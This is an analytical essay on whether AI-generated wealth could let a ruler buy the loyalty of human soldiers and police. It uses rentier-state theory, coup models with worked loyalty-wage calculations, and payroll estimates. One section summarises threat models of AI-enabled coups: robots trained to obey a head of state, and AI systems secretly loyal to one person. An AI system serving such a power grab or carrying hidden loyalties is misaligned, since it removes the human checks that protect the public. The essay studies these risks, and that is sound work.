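# Using AI-generated wealth to pay for a loyal human security force

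## Why do rulers depend on their enforcers, and what could AI wealth change?

Rulers rely on soldiers, police officers, guards and intelligence agents to make arrests, run prisons and shoot when ordered. These enforcers can refuse, change sides or seize power for themselves, so even a dictator has to keep them content. He also has to pay them, and most states have raised the money by taxing a working population.

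Artificial intelligence (AI) could end a ruler's need for taxpayers before it ends the need for soldiers. If AI systems come to do much of an economy's work, a ruler who owns them, taxes their owners or seizes their earnings could fund a state without relying much on ordinary people's earnings. AI wealth is that income after paying for chips, electricity and everything else the systems need. Can it also buy the soldiers and police the ruler would still need?

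Much of the recent writing on AI and the concentration of power considers a different possibility, in which armed machines replace soldiers and rulers no longer need soldiers' loyalty. A ruler could buy loyalty without such machines, but would need money, people willing to take it, and some reason to think they will stay loyal afterwards. Rulers with oil revenue have had the money for decades, so the idea can be tested against their experience.

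### The enforcer check

A ruler needs enforcers, who may not do what he wants. The enforcer check is the limit this places on his power. It has several parts, and money may affect some more than others.

The mildest form of resistance is refusal, in which enforcers openly decline to carry out an order or deliberately do it badly. A patrol might arrive an hour late, or a platoon might aim over the heads of a crowd. The ruler stays in office but does not get what he wanted. In defection, enforcers desert or join his opponents, and he loses people and weapons that his enemies may gain. In a coup, part of the armed forces or the ruling elite tries to take power for itself. Enforcers can also bargain without doing any of these things. Officers who could plausibly stage a coup or walk away can ask for higher pay, a larger budget, the dismissal of a minister or a voice in policy, and a prudent ruler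 may grant such demands before anyone makes them.

Bargaining makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an army can still check its ruler. An army that has attempted no coup in thirty years may have lost the ability to stage one, or it may already have received everything it would have staged one to get.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concerns the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces people in each. It describes two ways that security forces tie a government to human interests. First, a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies the recruits, because the forces might then overthrow it or let others do so. Second, the forces can use discretion, and either a whole organisation or a single member may refuse an order.

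A ruler who antagonises the armed forces risks a coup or defection. The army may also stay in its barracks while a crowd or a rival faction removes the ruler. Enforcers' discretion over how they carry out orders is a form of refusal. These risks give the forces bargaining power, because a ruler who fears them has good reason to make concessions early.

Where a ruler recruits soldiers matters a good deal, because soldiers with parents and cousins in a city have their own reasons to spare it. That protection extends about as far as their family ties, so a ruler who recruits from one province, one sect or another country may leave everyone else unprotected.

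The public does not necessarily gain when enforcers check a ruler. An army that removes a president over unpaid wages has limited his power, but the people he jailed may be no better off under the colonels. The effect of money depends on why the enforcers resist. A ruler can pay off an officer who threatens a coup to get a larger share of the state's income, but a conscript who will not shoot at his neighbours may not want money. Pay may therefore quiet the officer and leave the conscript as unreliable as before.

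Kulveit and colleagues discuss security forces as part of a larger argument about why states serve people. States have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and, following the social scientist Charles Tilly, they treat that reliance as a key driver of more inclusive and responsive institutions. A government that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Autocracies answer less directly to their citizens, but even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. AI could in time end the reliance on labour, taxes and soldiers, but it may not end all three at once. The idea of buying loyalty applies to the period when a state no longer needs workers' taxes but still needs human soldiers.

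### Rents, and the states that live on them

Some rulers have already escaped most of their dependence on taxpayers through rent. In economics, rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, beyond what it takes to keep the asset in use. If a barrel of oil sells for seventy dollars and costs ten to produce, including a normal return on the equipment, sixty dollars of the price is rent. Adam Smith argued that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from high prices.

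A rentier state lives mainly on such income and taxes its people little. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern sense in a 1970 study of Iran, applying it to countries that regularly receive large payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, built on this to explain how such money changes politics. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the rentier state with Beblawi, distinguished states that allocate wealth from states that rest on production.

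Beblawi lists four features of a rentier state. Rents predominate in the economy, which he admits is a matter of judgment. The rents come from abroad. Only a few people generate them, while the majority distributes or spends them. The government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their labour force.

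This theory explains why the government is the main recipient of the rent. The few who control a large external rent hold economic power. Beblawi argues that they can use it to take political power too, and that if they don't, the political elite will take the rent from them. Either way, the same people end up controlling both the money and the government. This is relevant to AI wealth when the few are the owners of AI companies.

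Citizens who pay virtually no tax demand much less of a say in government, and the state's budget becomes a programme of payments to them. Beblawi connects this with an older "tradition of buying loyalty and allegiance" among the tribes from which the Gulf states grew. His clearest example is Kuwait in the early 1950s, where Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim wanted the notable families to have a stake in the new state, so the government bought land from them at prices that had little to do with the market. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates adopted the practice within a decade or two.

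In Beblawi's account, the people who receive money are landowners, merchants, contractors and civil servants. He hardly mentions soldiers, though he lists defence and national security among the services that oil governments provide. His account therefore gives good reason to think that rent can keep people quiet who might otherwise ask for a vote, but it does not show that rent can buy the obedience of armed enforcers.

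Beblawi comes closest to that subject when he discusses aid between governments. Oil states gave money to poorer Arab states much as they did at home, to buy allegiance, "or rather avoid trouble". After the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel, they shifted their financial commitments from Egypt to Iraq, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which he calls more assertive. He hints that the Baath party, which governed both Iraq and Syria, had a part in attacks in Kuwait and the Emirates that the governments there preferred to overlook. If his reading is right, the oil states paid those who could harm them, and the recipients kept the power to do so. A ruler who pays an army to stay loyal may be in a similar position.

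### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that AGI resembles oil because it takes immense capital to develop, a handful of companies and states will probably control it, and those who live on the income will not need people for revenue. The title plays on the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies.

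On this account, powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they affect whether the organisation keeps its power, by voting or by posing a credible threat. AI income directly affects the tax motive but does not by itself remove the fear of losing power. A ruler could try to deal with that fear by spending the income on enforcers, though this is not Drago and Laine's main focus.

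The core chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* compares corporate tax revenue with oil revenue as a rough gauge of how far the change has gone. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of state revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The chapter predicts that the curse will be taking hold once the budgets of rich countries start to look like these, with taxes on AI companies and their customers in place of oil money. Norway fits the comparison poorly, as the chapter recognises, because its people have done extremely well out of oil. The chapter credits the stable democracy and capable civil service that the country already had before it found oil. A large rent seems to free a ruler from the public mainly where institutions already let him spend it as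 he likes.

The comparison is further complicated by Beblawi's requirement that the rent come from abroad. He reasoned that domestic rent only transfers money within a productive economy, so the state still depends on the people who do the producing. A government that taxes AI firms selling mainly to businesses at home would fail his test. But if machines did most of the producing, the economy would need fewer productive people. The closer it came to full automation, the less it would matter where the customers lived. With only partial automation, Beblawi's objection still holds, because the ruler depends on a working population for some of the money that pays the guards.

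Drago and Laine think the AI version of the curse would be stronger than the original. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and managing it still takes people. Drago and Laine expect AI and robotics to remove the need for people in the economy, the bureaucracy and the military.

Oil-rich rulers have made very different choices about whom to pay. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country was desperately poor in the 1970s, had one autocrat in power for decades, and had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the state barely developed outside the security services, most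 people remained in abject poverty, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

Equatorial Guinea looks much like this arrangement, with a ruler who has a large rent, a functioning security apparatus and little other state. We cannot tell from the comparison whether paying that apparatus kept him in office. Eibl and Hertog explain the generosity of rulers like Oman's by credible threats of revolt, which made it worthwhile to provide welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would have the same effect under advanced AI. They argue that a ruler who made concessions could return to repression later, that AI would help him spot nearly all major threats, and that cheap autonomous drones might make an armed uprising hopeless.

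### Replacement and purchase

The drones are an example of one of the two ways AI could weaken enforcers' check on rulers, which is to replace the enforcers with machines. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines this method in detail, argues that even dictators rely on others today, and that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A leader has to earn and maintain the loyalty of human personnel, but developers could build AI systems that obey one person from the start.

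One of the report's invented scenarios describes how this might happen without any plan for a coup. As tension with a rival power rises, a military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots need not make up the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. After a takeover, the new ruler could then replace even his closest human allies.

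Forethought says this depends on armies widely deploying AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025. Drago and Laine argue that an AI army would make a coup easier because fewer people would have to go along with an order, but that its builders could also make a coup harder by writing strict permissions into the software. They leave open which effect would be larger.

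The other route is to keep human enforcers and use AI wealth to pay them so well that they do not want to refuse, defect or rebel. In a single sentence on rentier states, Kulveit and colleagues write that a state's ability to distribute wealth lets it keep the loyalty of key groups, such as social elites and the military. They cite the 1987 book by Beblawi and Luciani, but Beblawi's own essay, as we have seen, concerns civilians. When Kulveit and colleagues discuss how AI would affect the security forces, they write about automation and surveillance and do not return to pay. Forethought's main risk factors all concern AI systems: systems openly loyal to one leader, systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to powerful ones. Drago and Laine also expect machines when they discuss armies. The main arguments in this literature do not depend on the loyalty of well-paid soldiers.

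Drago and Laine observe that money is surprisingly bad at buying the best human work, because buyers often cannot judge talent and the most talented people tend to care about things other than money. They are writing about scientists and company founders, but their point is also a reason to doubt that a ruler could buy loyalty. A soldier's loyalty is probably at least as hard to judge from outside as talent, and a ruler tends to learn about it in a crisis, when it is too late to hire someone else.

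Drago and Laine also expect robotics to arrive later than AGI, and they allow for a period in which AI does office work while people still do physical labour. Guarding a palace, searching a house and holding a street are physical labour. If Drago and Laine are right about the order, a ruler could have very large AI revenues for some years before machines could replace his police, and during those years he would have to pay people to do this work.

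It is unclear what the pay would achieve, and the record of oil states, foreign guards and mercenaries could support any of three answers. The first is that pay may remove the check that enforcers place on a ruler. Enforcers with enough to lose would turn down plotters and carry out orders they dislike, so well-paid forces would probably hold together in a crisis and fire when told to. The amount of pay needed depends on how much people would gain by carrying out a successful coup.

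Pay may instead change who can restrain the ruler. A ruler who buys off the regular army can come to depend on the commander who distributes the money, the guard unit nearest the palace, or a foreign government that lets its citizens serve him. The forces would look loyal from outside while their pay, offices and influence over policy kept growing.

Alternatively, pay may keep enforcers loyal for a limited time, from the first large AI incomes until machines can do a soldier's job. After that, the ruler would have little reason to keep paying them. Enforcers who saw this coming would have reason to act against the ruler sooner, while they still had the weapons.

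## What wage keeps an armed force from seizing power?

Soldiers who could overthrow a ruler have reason to compare what he pays them with what they could take from him. The loyalty wage is the lowest pay at which they do better by staying loyal. When the ruler is rich, this wage depends mostly on how much soldiers would gain from a successful coup and how likely a coup is to succeed, and civilian earnings have little effect. A ruler who grows rich from AI therefore also gives his soldiers more to gain by removing him.

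### The elite and its army

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models the problem mathematically with three groups: a rich elite that holds power, a poorer majority of citizens, and soldiers whom the elite recruits from that majority. A democracy would tax the elite to pay for public goods, so the elite wants to prevent democracy, and in the model only an army can do that. But an army that can repress the citizens can also overthrow the elite.

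The model runs in periods, which we can treat as years. Each year the elite decides whether to have an army and announces a wage. The soldiers decide whether to attempt a coup and, if not, whether to repress the citizens. If a coup succeeds, the soldiers rule permanently, raise as much tax as they can and share the proceeds. If it fails, the country becomes a democracy, the new government disbands the army, and the soldiers return to ordinary work.

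The elite announces the wage at the start of the year but pays it at the end, and only to soldiers who have repressed the citizens and have not attempted a coup. Soldiers who attempt a coup therefore lose that year's wage as well as everything they would have earned later, whereas soldiers paid in advance would lose only the later earnings.

This leaves the elite with three choices. It can do without an army and pay no tax for one last year, after which the country becomes a democracy for good. It can build an army and pay an efficiency wage, meaning pay above the going rate that gives workers something to lose by misbehaving. Or it can build an army, pay too little to keep it loyal, and risk a coup.

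In the basic model, the elite never risks a coup. A coup attempt disrupts production, and a successful one installs soldiers who tax more heavily than a democracy would, so the elite would rather concede democracy immediately. It builds and pays an army only when repression is likely enough to work. Even if repression never failed, the elite would pay for an army only if the tax that covered the soldiers' wages were lower than the tax a democracy would impose, discounted slightly because the democratic tax would start a year later.

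Acemoglu and colleagues get a different result when they add years in which the elite is safe from both coups and democracy. The elite must set the wage before it knows whether the coming year will be safe. If dangerous years are neither too rare nor too common, and repression would probably fail in them, the elite keeps an army, pays it nothing, and accepts that the soldiers will attempt a coup in a dangerous year. If repression would probably work, the elite pays the full wage every year. A ruler who usually feels secure may therefore underpay his army even when he could afford the full wage.

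When the elite does pay, the lowest wage that prevents a coup is:

w = βγm + β(1 − γ)a

Here γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, and m is what each soldier would receive every year under a military dictatorship. The soldier's outside option, a, is what he would receive each year as an ordinary worker in a democracy. The discount factor, β, is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. The chance that repression fails drops out of the formula because soldiers whose regime collapses can still threaten the new democracy with a coup, which is worth as much to them as a coup against the elite.

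### A simplified loyalty wage

A ruler who lives on rents has less need for taxes and workers, so we can simplify the model by leaving them out. This version does not appear in the paper. Suppose the ruler receives rents R every year and employs x soldiers. If a coup succeeds, the soldiers split all of R equally every year from then on.

A loyal soldier receives w every year, which is worth w/(1 − β) today. A rebel gets nothing in the year of the coup. After that he receives R/x a year if the coup succeeded and a if it failed, so rebelling is worth β[γR/x + (1 − γ)a]/(1 − β) today. Both sides contain the same division by 1 − β, which cancels, and loyalty therefore requires:

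w ≥ β[γR/x + (1 − γ)a]

This example assumes that a ruler collects rents of $500 billion a year and employs 200,000 soldiers. Whether AI could bring one ruler that much is a separate question. It also assumes a coup has a 30 per cent chance of success, each soldier has an outside option of $20,000, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the soldiers split the rents equally after a successful coup, each would receive $2.5 million a year. A 30 per cent chance of that is worth $750,000, and a 70 per cent chance of $20,000 is worth $14,000. Multiplying the sum by 0.95 gives a loyalty wage of about $726,000. The whole force would cost about $145 billion, or 29 per cent of rents.

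If the ruler paid in advance, rebels would keep the current year's wage, and the loyalty wage would rise to $764,000. Paying in arrears saves him only about 5 per cent, because most of the deterrent comes from the loss of later years' wages.

The table changes the ruler's rents and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly rents | Loyalty wage | Total bill | Share of rents | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
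| $50 billion | $85,000 | $17 billion | 34% | $33 billion |
| $500 billion | $726,000 | $145 billion | 29.0% | $355 billion |
| $5 trillion | $7.1 million | $1.43 trillion | 28.6% | $3.57 trillion |

The bill as a share of rents is βγ + β(1 − γ)ax/R. The second term, which reflects civilian earnings, shrinks towards zero as rents grow, so the share approaches βγ, which is 28.5 per cent here. A tenfold rise in rents alone therefore raises the soldiers' pay almost tenfold, although it also leaves the ruler with far more money after he has paid them.

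The wage that overcomes soldiers' refusal to repress works differently from the wage that prevents a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that soldiers in their model never refuse to repress without attempting a coup. Soldiers who only refused would lose the year's pay and bring about a democracy that they could then threaten with a coup, so they would do better to attempt the coup at once. The model assumes that soldiers care only about money, but real enforcers may also have scruples about their orders or fear prosecution or revenge.

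Suppose an enforcer who refuses an order loses his job and could earn $20,000 a year elsewhere. If he would need an extra $50,000 a year to carry out such orders, he would obey for $70,000. Paying 200,000 people at that rate costs $14 billion a year, which is 2.8 per cent of annual rents of $500 billion but only 0.28 per cent of rents of $5 trillion. The wage in this calculation doesn't depend on the ruler's income, so a much richer ruler could spend a tiny share of that income to buy this kind of obedience from anyone willing to sell it.

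Soldiers who stand aside during an uprising may also have a much better alternative than civilian work. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their members have less reason to save the ruler. If the next government would keep them on at similar pay, they would lose very little by standing aside. If that government would share the country's AI income with everyone, the cost of keeping soldiers from refusing orders could rise with the ruler's wealth after all.

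### Do soldiers always want more money?

The loyalty wage is $726,000 if an extra dollar benefits a rich soldier as much as a poor one. Most people probably value extra income less as they get richer, which makes a secure salary more attractive compared with a gamble on a fortune. A common way to model this is to measure the benefit of income by its square root, so a person needs four times the income to be twice as well off.

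The condition becomes √w ≥ β[γ√(R/x) + (1 − γ)√a]. With the same figures, the loyalty wage falls to about $297,000 and the bill to $59 billion, or 12 per cent of rents. As the ruler gets richer, that share falls towards (βγ)², or about 8 per cent.

The share of rents spent on loyalty would keep falling as the ruler grew richer if there were an income beyond which soldiers stopped caring about money. If each extra dollar mattered equally up to $1 million a year and not at all above that, the loyalty wage would be about $298,000 however rich the ruler became. Paying it would take 12 per cent of rents of $500 billion, but 1.2 per cent of rents of $5 trillion. The claim that wealth does not make loyalty cheaper therefore depends on soldiers continuing to want more at very high incomes. That assumption may be wrong for most sergeants, but it is more plausible for the kind of colonel who leads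 coups, since he may want to govern as well as to be rich.

The threat of punishment also lowers the wage needed to keep soldiers loyal. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that soldiers who fail in a coup simply return to ordinary work, but real rulers imprison or shoot them. If a soldier regards that as equivalent to losing $500,000 every year, the loyalty wage in the original calculation falls from $726,000 to $380,000, and the wage bill falls to 15 per cent of rents. A fixed punishment has less effect as rents grow, however, and at rents of $5 trillion the share is back up to 27 per cent.

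### Do soldiers act together?

In their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume no conflict within the army, so a single commander can decide for everyone, and every soldier receives the same wage. They acknowledge that in practice the army's interest more likely means high incomes for senior officers, larger defence budgets and its preferred foreign policy.

The formula suggests that a ruler would save little by paying only those officers if they could take power alone. The total cost depends mainly on how much they could seize, and hardly at all on how many people would share it. If 2,000 officers could stage a coup and keep all the rents, each would need about $71 million a year to stay loyal. The total would be $143 billion, almost the same as for 200,000 soldiers.

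Soldiers' difficulty in acting together probably helps the ruler more. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) lists some of the obstacles: plotters have to prepare in secret, any of them may go back on the plan, and they need to win over or neutralise the units that know nothing about it. A ruler can make this harder by promising a fortune to anyone who informs on a plot. He pays that reward only when someone claims it, whereas he pays a loyalty wage to the whole force every year. In the formula, all of these obstacles lower γ, the chance of success.

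McMahon and Slantchev also consider whether a very large and complicated army might be too hard for any general to organise. They suggest this could explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China have stayed out of politics, but they expect such cases to be rare because most countries have too few people to maintain an army that size.

### Dividing the armed forces

A ruler can try to lower γ by counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among rival units, for example by creating a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's command. Plotters in one unit must then expect resistance from another. If this cut the chance of success from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the loyalty wage in the basic example would fall from $726,000 to about $255,000. The bill would fall by $94 billion a year, to 10 per cent of rents, so a ruler could spend a great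 deal on a second force and still save money.

The saving is smaller if the winning force would not share the rents with its rival. Suppose the ruler divides his 200,000 soldiers into two forces of 100,000, either of which could take power alone and keep all the rents. A successful rebel would now receive $5 million a year instead of $2.5 million. If each force has a 10 per cent chance of success, the loyalty wage is $492,000 and the total bill is $98 billion, or 20 per cent of rents. If each had a 15 per cent chance, the ruler would save nothing, because half the chance of twice the prize is worth the same to a soldier. In this simplified setting, counterbalancing saves money only if it lowers the combined chance of a coup across all the units. This calculation is pessimistic, since the winners would probably have to share some of the money with the defeated force to keep it quiet.

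Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, according to the political scientist Erica De Bruin, whose research is discussed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*. But the practice may also have downsides. For example, McMahon and Slantchev mention that measures that make it hard for commanders to coordinate a coup can also make it hard for them to coordinate a battle.

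A ruler can lower γ more simply by keeping the whole army weak. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) uses Tunisia as its main example. Presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali relied on internal security forces and kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. This worked for decades, but such security forces do not have enough people or equipment to stop an uprising of tens of thousands. The army had few privileges and so had little reason to save Ben Ali. When protesters overwhelmed his police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff defied his order to help them, and Ben Ali fled the country.

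### Promises about future pay

A wage of $726,000 keeps the soldiers loyal because they expect to receive it every year, and the prospect of losing that income makes a coup unattractive. If they expect the ruler to stop paying, they need far more money now to stay loyal. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone would gain by making a promise but cannot make others believe it.

Acemoglu and colleagues find the problem in new democracies that inherit a powerful army. A democracy in their model has no use for soldiers who repress citizens, and everyone knows that it will disband them as soon as it can, which takes a year. Until then it can offer the soldiers one year's pay. That payment has to make up for everything they would give up by not seizing power, so the lowest wage that prevents a coup becomes:

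w = [β/(1 − β)]γ(m − a)

With the figures from the basic example, this comes to $14.1 million per soldier, or $2.8 trillion in total. That is more than five times the government's yearly income, whereas a secure ruler can buy loyalty with 29 per cent of his. The government could afford the payment only if the chance of a successful coup were below about 5 per cent. Citizens in the model would always rather pay than face a coup, and soldiers would accept high wages in later years in return for not seizing power, but the coup happens because neither side can rely on that bargain.

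Acemoglu and colleagues show that a government cannot earn the soldiers' trust by keeping its word over time, even when each side can base its decisions on how the other has behaved. Once the government has disbanded the soldiers, they can no longer punish it for breaking a promise.

McMahon and Slantchev are not convinced. They point out that no government can disband an army overnight, and that a government has good reason to keep paying its army as long as the army could stage a coup. An extension of the original model partly supports their view. If a foreign enemy makes the army necessary for defence, soldiers can expect to keep their jobs for longer, and a new democracy can more easily prevent a coup. The disagreement is then about how quickly an employer can get rid of its soldiers. Soldiers who expected machines to replace them would have to judge how quickly a ruler with AI wealth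 could do so.

Rulers whose soldiers do not trust them may keep a smaller army or build a larger one. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) studies governments that know a strong army may turn on them. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise it, severe conflict over public spending can leave a ruler unable to promise a high enough wage to an army of the ideal size, so he keeps a smaller one and accepts weaker protection. In a study of civil wars, Acemoglu and co-authors (2009) find that a government may instead build a larger army than it needs to defeat the rebels, because the army's size acts as a commitment not to reform it later.

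Shared history can also make a ruler's promises believable. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because the leader and his commanders have fought a long war together. He had to give them control over troops to win it, and their years of dealing with one another make later agreements to share power credible. A ruler who hires his enforcers with new money has no such history with them and would have to convince them some other way that the pay will continue.

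### What more natural wealth does

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to a country with a natural resource, such as oil, that produces the same income every year. The elite owns the resource at first, but either a democracy or a military government would tax away all of the income.

Natural resources make coups against new democracies more likely because they give soldiers more to gain by taking power, and the extra revenue is not enough for the government to compensate them. In the simplified figures, with rents of only $5 billion, a successful rebel would receive $25,000 a year, barely more than his outside option of $20,000. A new democracy could afford to prevent a coup with up to a 26 per cent chance of success. With rents of $50 billion, that limit falls below 6 per cent, and it changes little as rents rise further. In the paper, the resource also improves the outside option,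 because a democracy spends the money on public goods, but soldiers who take power gain more, so the result is the same.

When an elite already rules with the help of an army, more oil gives it a stronger reason to hold on to power and more money to buy off its soldiers, but also makes the soldiers more tempted to take over, which raises the wage they require. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the size of the army. Acemoglu and colleagues find that once resource income is high enough, and the army is large enough that each soldier's share of the spoils would be small, a further increase in income makes the elite more likely to choose repression.

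In the basic example, a ruler who gave up his army would keep all $500 billion for one year and nothing afterwards, while one who paid the loyalty wage would keep about $355 billion a year for as long as repression worked. A ruler would therefore pay the wage unless he expected to lose power very soon, even though it would take more than a quarter of his income. The high price of loyalty would not protect the public from him, because he could afford it.

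### Threats and bargaining

Unlike these calculations, McMahon and Slantchev's model centers on an enemy that would still be there after a coup, either a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. A general who overthrows the ruler has to defeat that enemy himself before he can enjoy power.

In the model's numerical example, ruling the country is worth 1, death or prison is worth 0, and a general's present position is worth 0.25. Attempting a coup subtracts 0.30 from his total. His forces are four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, which gives a coup an 80 per cent chance of success. If the enemy is only as strong as the guards, the general also has an 80 per cent chance of defeating it. Staying loyal is then worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. If the enemy is as strong as the general's own forces, his chance of defeating it falls to 50 per cent. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a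 coup 0.10, so he stays loyal.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always avoid a coup by giving the general the right amount of military resources, though sometimes this leaves the army too weak to meet the threat. Coups can happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If she expects a powerful enemy, she gives him a strong army, and he may use it against her when he learns that the enemy is weak. Coups still happen even though the model puts no limit on the ruler's budget, because more money would not help her learn how dangerous the enemy is.

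In the model, better weapons and training raise the chance that a coup succeeds, while salaries and pensions make the present arrangement more attractive to soldiers. If a ruler spent his AI wealth on both, the weapons and training could raise the loyalty wage he had to pay.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the elite sets the wage, and soldiers can only accept it or rebel. The loyalty wage is therefore the least a ruler can pay, and soldiers who can bargain may get more. A ruler who would lose everything in a coup should be willing to give up most of his income to prevent one. Dragu and Przeworski, in *Preventive Repression* (2018), model security agents who use political influence to take a share of a ruler's gains from power without a coup.

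Svolik (2013) argues in *Contracting on Violence* that soldiers' ability to make such demands depends on how much the ruler relies on them to repress the public. In his account, a ruler who does not need the army for repression, or who accepts some danger from the public to avoid relying on it, can keep it under full political control. A ruler who faces an exceptionally large threat from the public has to give the army whatever it asks for. Between these extremes, soldiers threaten to intervene, and the government defies them to find out whether they mean it. Svolik therefore predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the public is intermediate, and he reports that data from many countries support this.

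A government and its army can misjudge a bargain and end up with a coup that both would rather have avoided. In 1998, while he was popular, Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif forced out an army chief. A year later, after his popularity had declined, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed Sharif.

Soldiers with this kind of power often want more than wages. Svolik compares the businesses the Egyptian and Syrian armies run with the gifts Roman emperors gave their guards. Cuba's governments in the 1930s depended on the army to control disorder at home. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget in 1936 and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools, the army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress did so because it was sure that refusing would lead to a coup, and the next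 president went along with military rule for the rest of the decade.

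## Could AI income pay for such a force, and who would control the money?

A ruler with the income of a large oil exporter could pay a guard corps several times the usual wage. The leading AI companies now have enough revenue to do the same, but their costs still exceed their revenue. Even if they became very profitable, the money would reach a government or an owner through tax laws, budgets and company boards, and other people involved in those decisions could stop it from being spent on an army.

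### The payroll

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, estimates that Bahrain's police, national guard and coastguard have about 11,000 people, and that the Saudi National Guard, which is separate from the regular army, has about 130,000. American state and local agencies had about 788,000 full-time sworn officers in 2018, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

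If good pay in the two Gulf monarchies is $40,000 a year, the 130,000 Saudi guardsmen would cost $5.2 billion a year, or $26 billion at five times that pay. For the United States we can assume $80,000, which is close to what the median police officer earns.

| Force | People | Good local pay | Yearly payroll | At five times the pay | At ten times the pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, internal forces | 11,000 | $40,000 | $0.44 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.4 billion |
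| Saudi National Guard | 130,000 | $40,000 | $5.2 billion | $26 billion | $52 billion |
| US state and local police | 788,000 | $80,000 | $63 billion | $315 billion | $630 billion |

The Saudi row leaves out the interior ministry's police and the regular army. Pay is also only part of a force's cost. American state and local governments spent about $135 billion on police in 2021, roughly twice the payroll in the table, because they also buy vehicles and buildings and employ civilian staff. Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget gave about 121 billion riyals ($32 billion) to security and regional administration, which includes provincial government as well as policing.

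Paying the National Guard five times as much would add about $21 billion a year to Saudi spending. The kingdom plans to spend around 263 billion riyals ($70 billion) on its military in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026), so the raise would equal about 30 per cent of that. The government could find the money, but the raise would increase its expected $51 billion deficit by about 40 per cent. It would presumably be reluctant to cut the $145 billion it plans to spend on education, health, social development and municipal services.

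Five times good pay might still be too little to prevent a coup. The Saudi government received about $200 billion from oil in 2024. If 130,000 guardsmen could seize all of it, with the same 30 per cent chance of success, the simplified loyalty wage would be about $465,000 a year each, or $60 billion in total. That is more than ten times good local pay, but a ruler with that much oil money could afford it.

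Oil income can also fall suddenly. War disrupted Saudi exports in 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows* (2026) reports that the finance ministry expects oil activity to shrink by 21.8 per cent this year and the deficit to reach 245 billion riyals, up from the 165 billion it had planned. A ruler who has promised his guards $60 billion a year needs savings or credit to keep paying them through a year like that.

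### Why AI revenue is not yet rent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published audited accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that rate, it would bring in $68 billion a year.

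The figures for OpenAI, which remains private, are less certain. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, based on documents that OpenAI gave its investors and The Wall Street Journal saw. Unnamed people told the same newspaper that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, but Reuters could not immediately verify the newspaper's report (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

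Annualised revenue also tends to overstate income. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the company put this measure at about $50 billion in October, a month after telling investors it was $70 billion, so using the older figure overstates OpenAI's sales.

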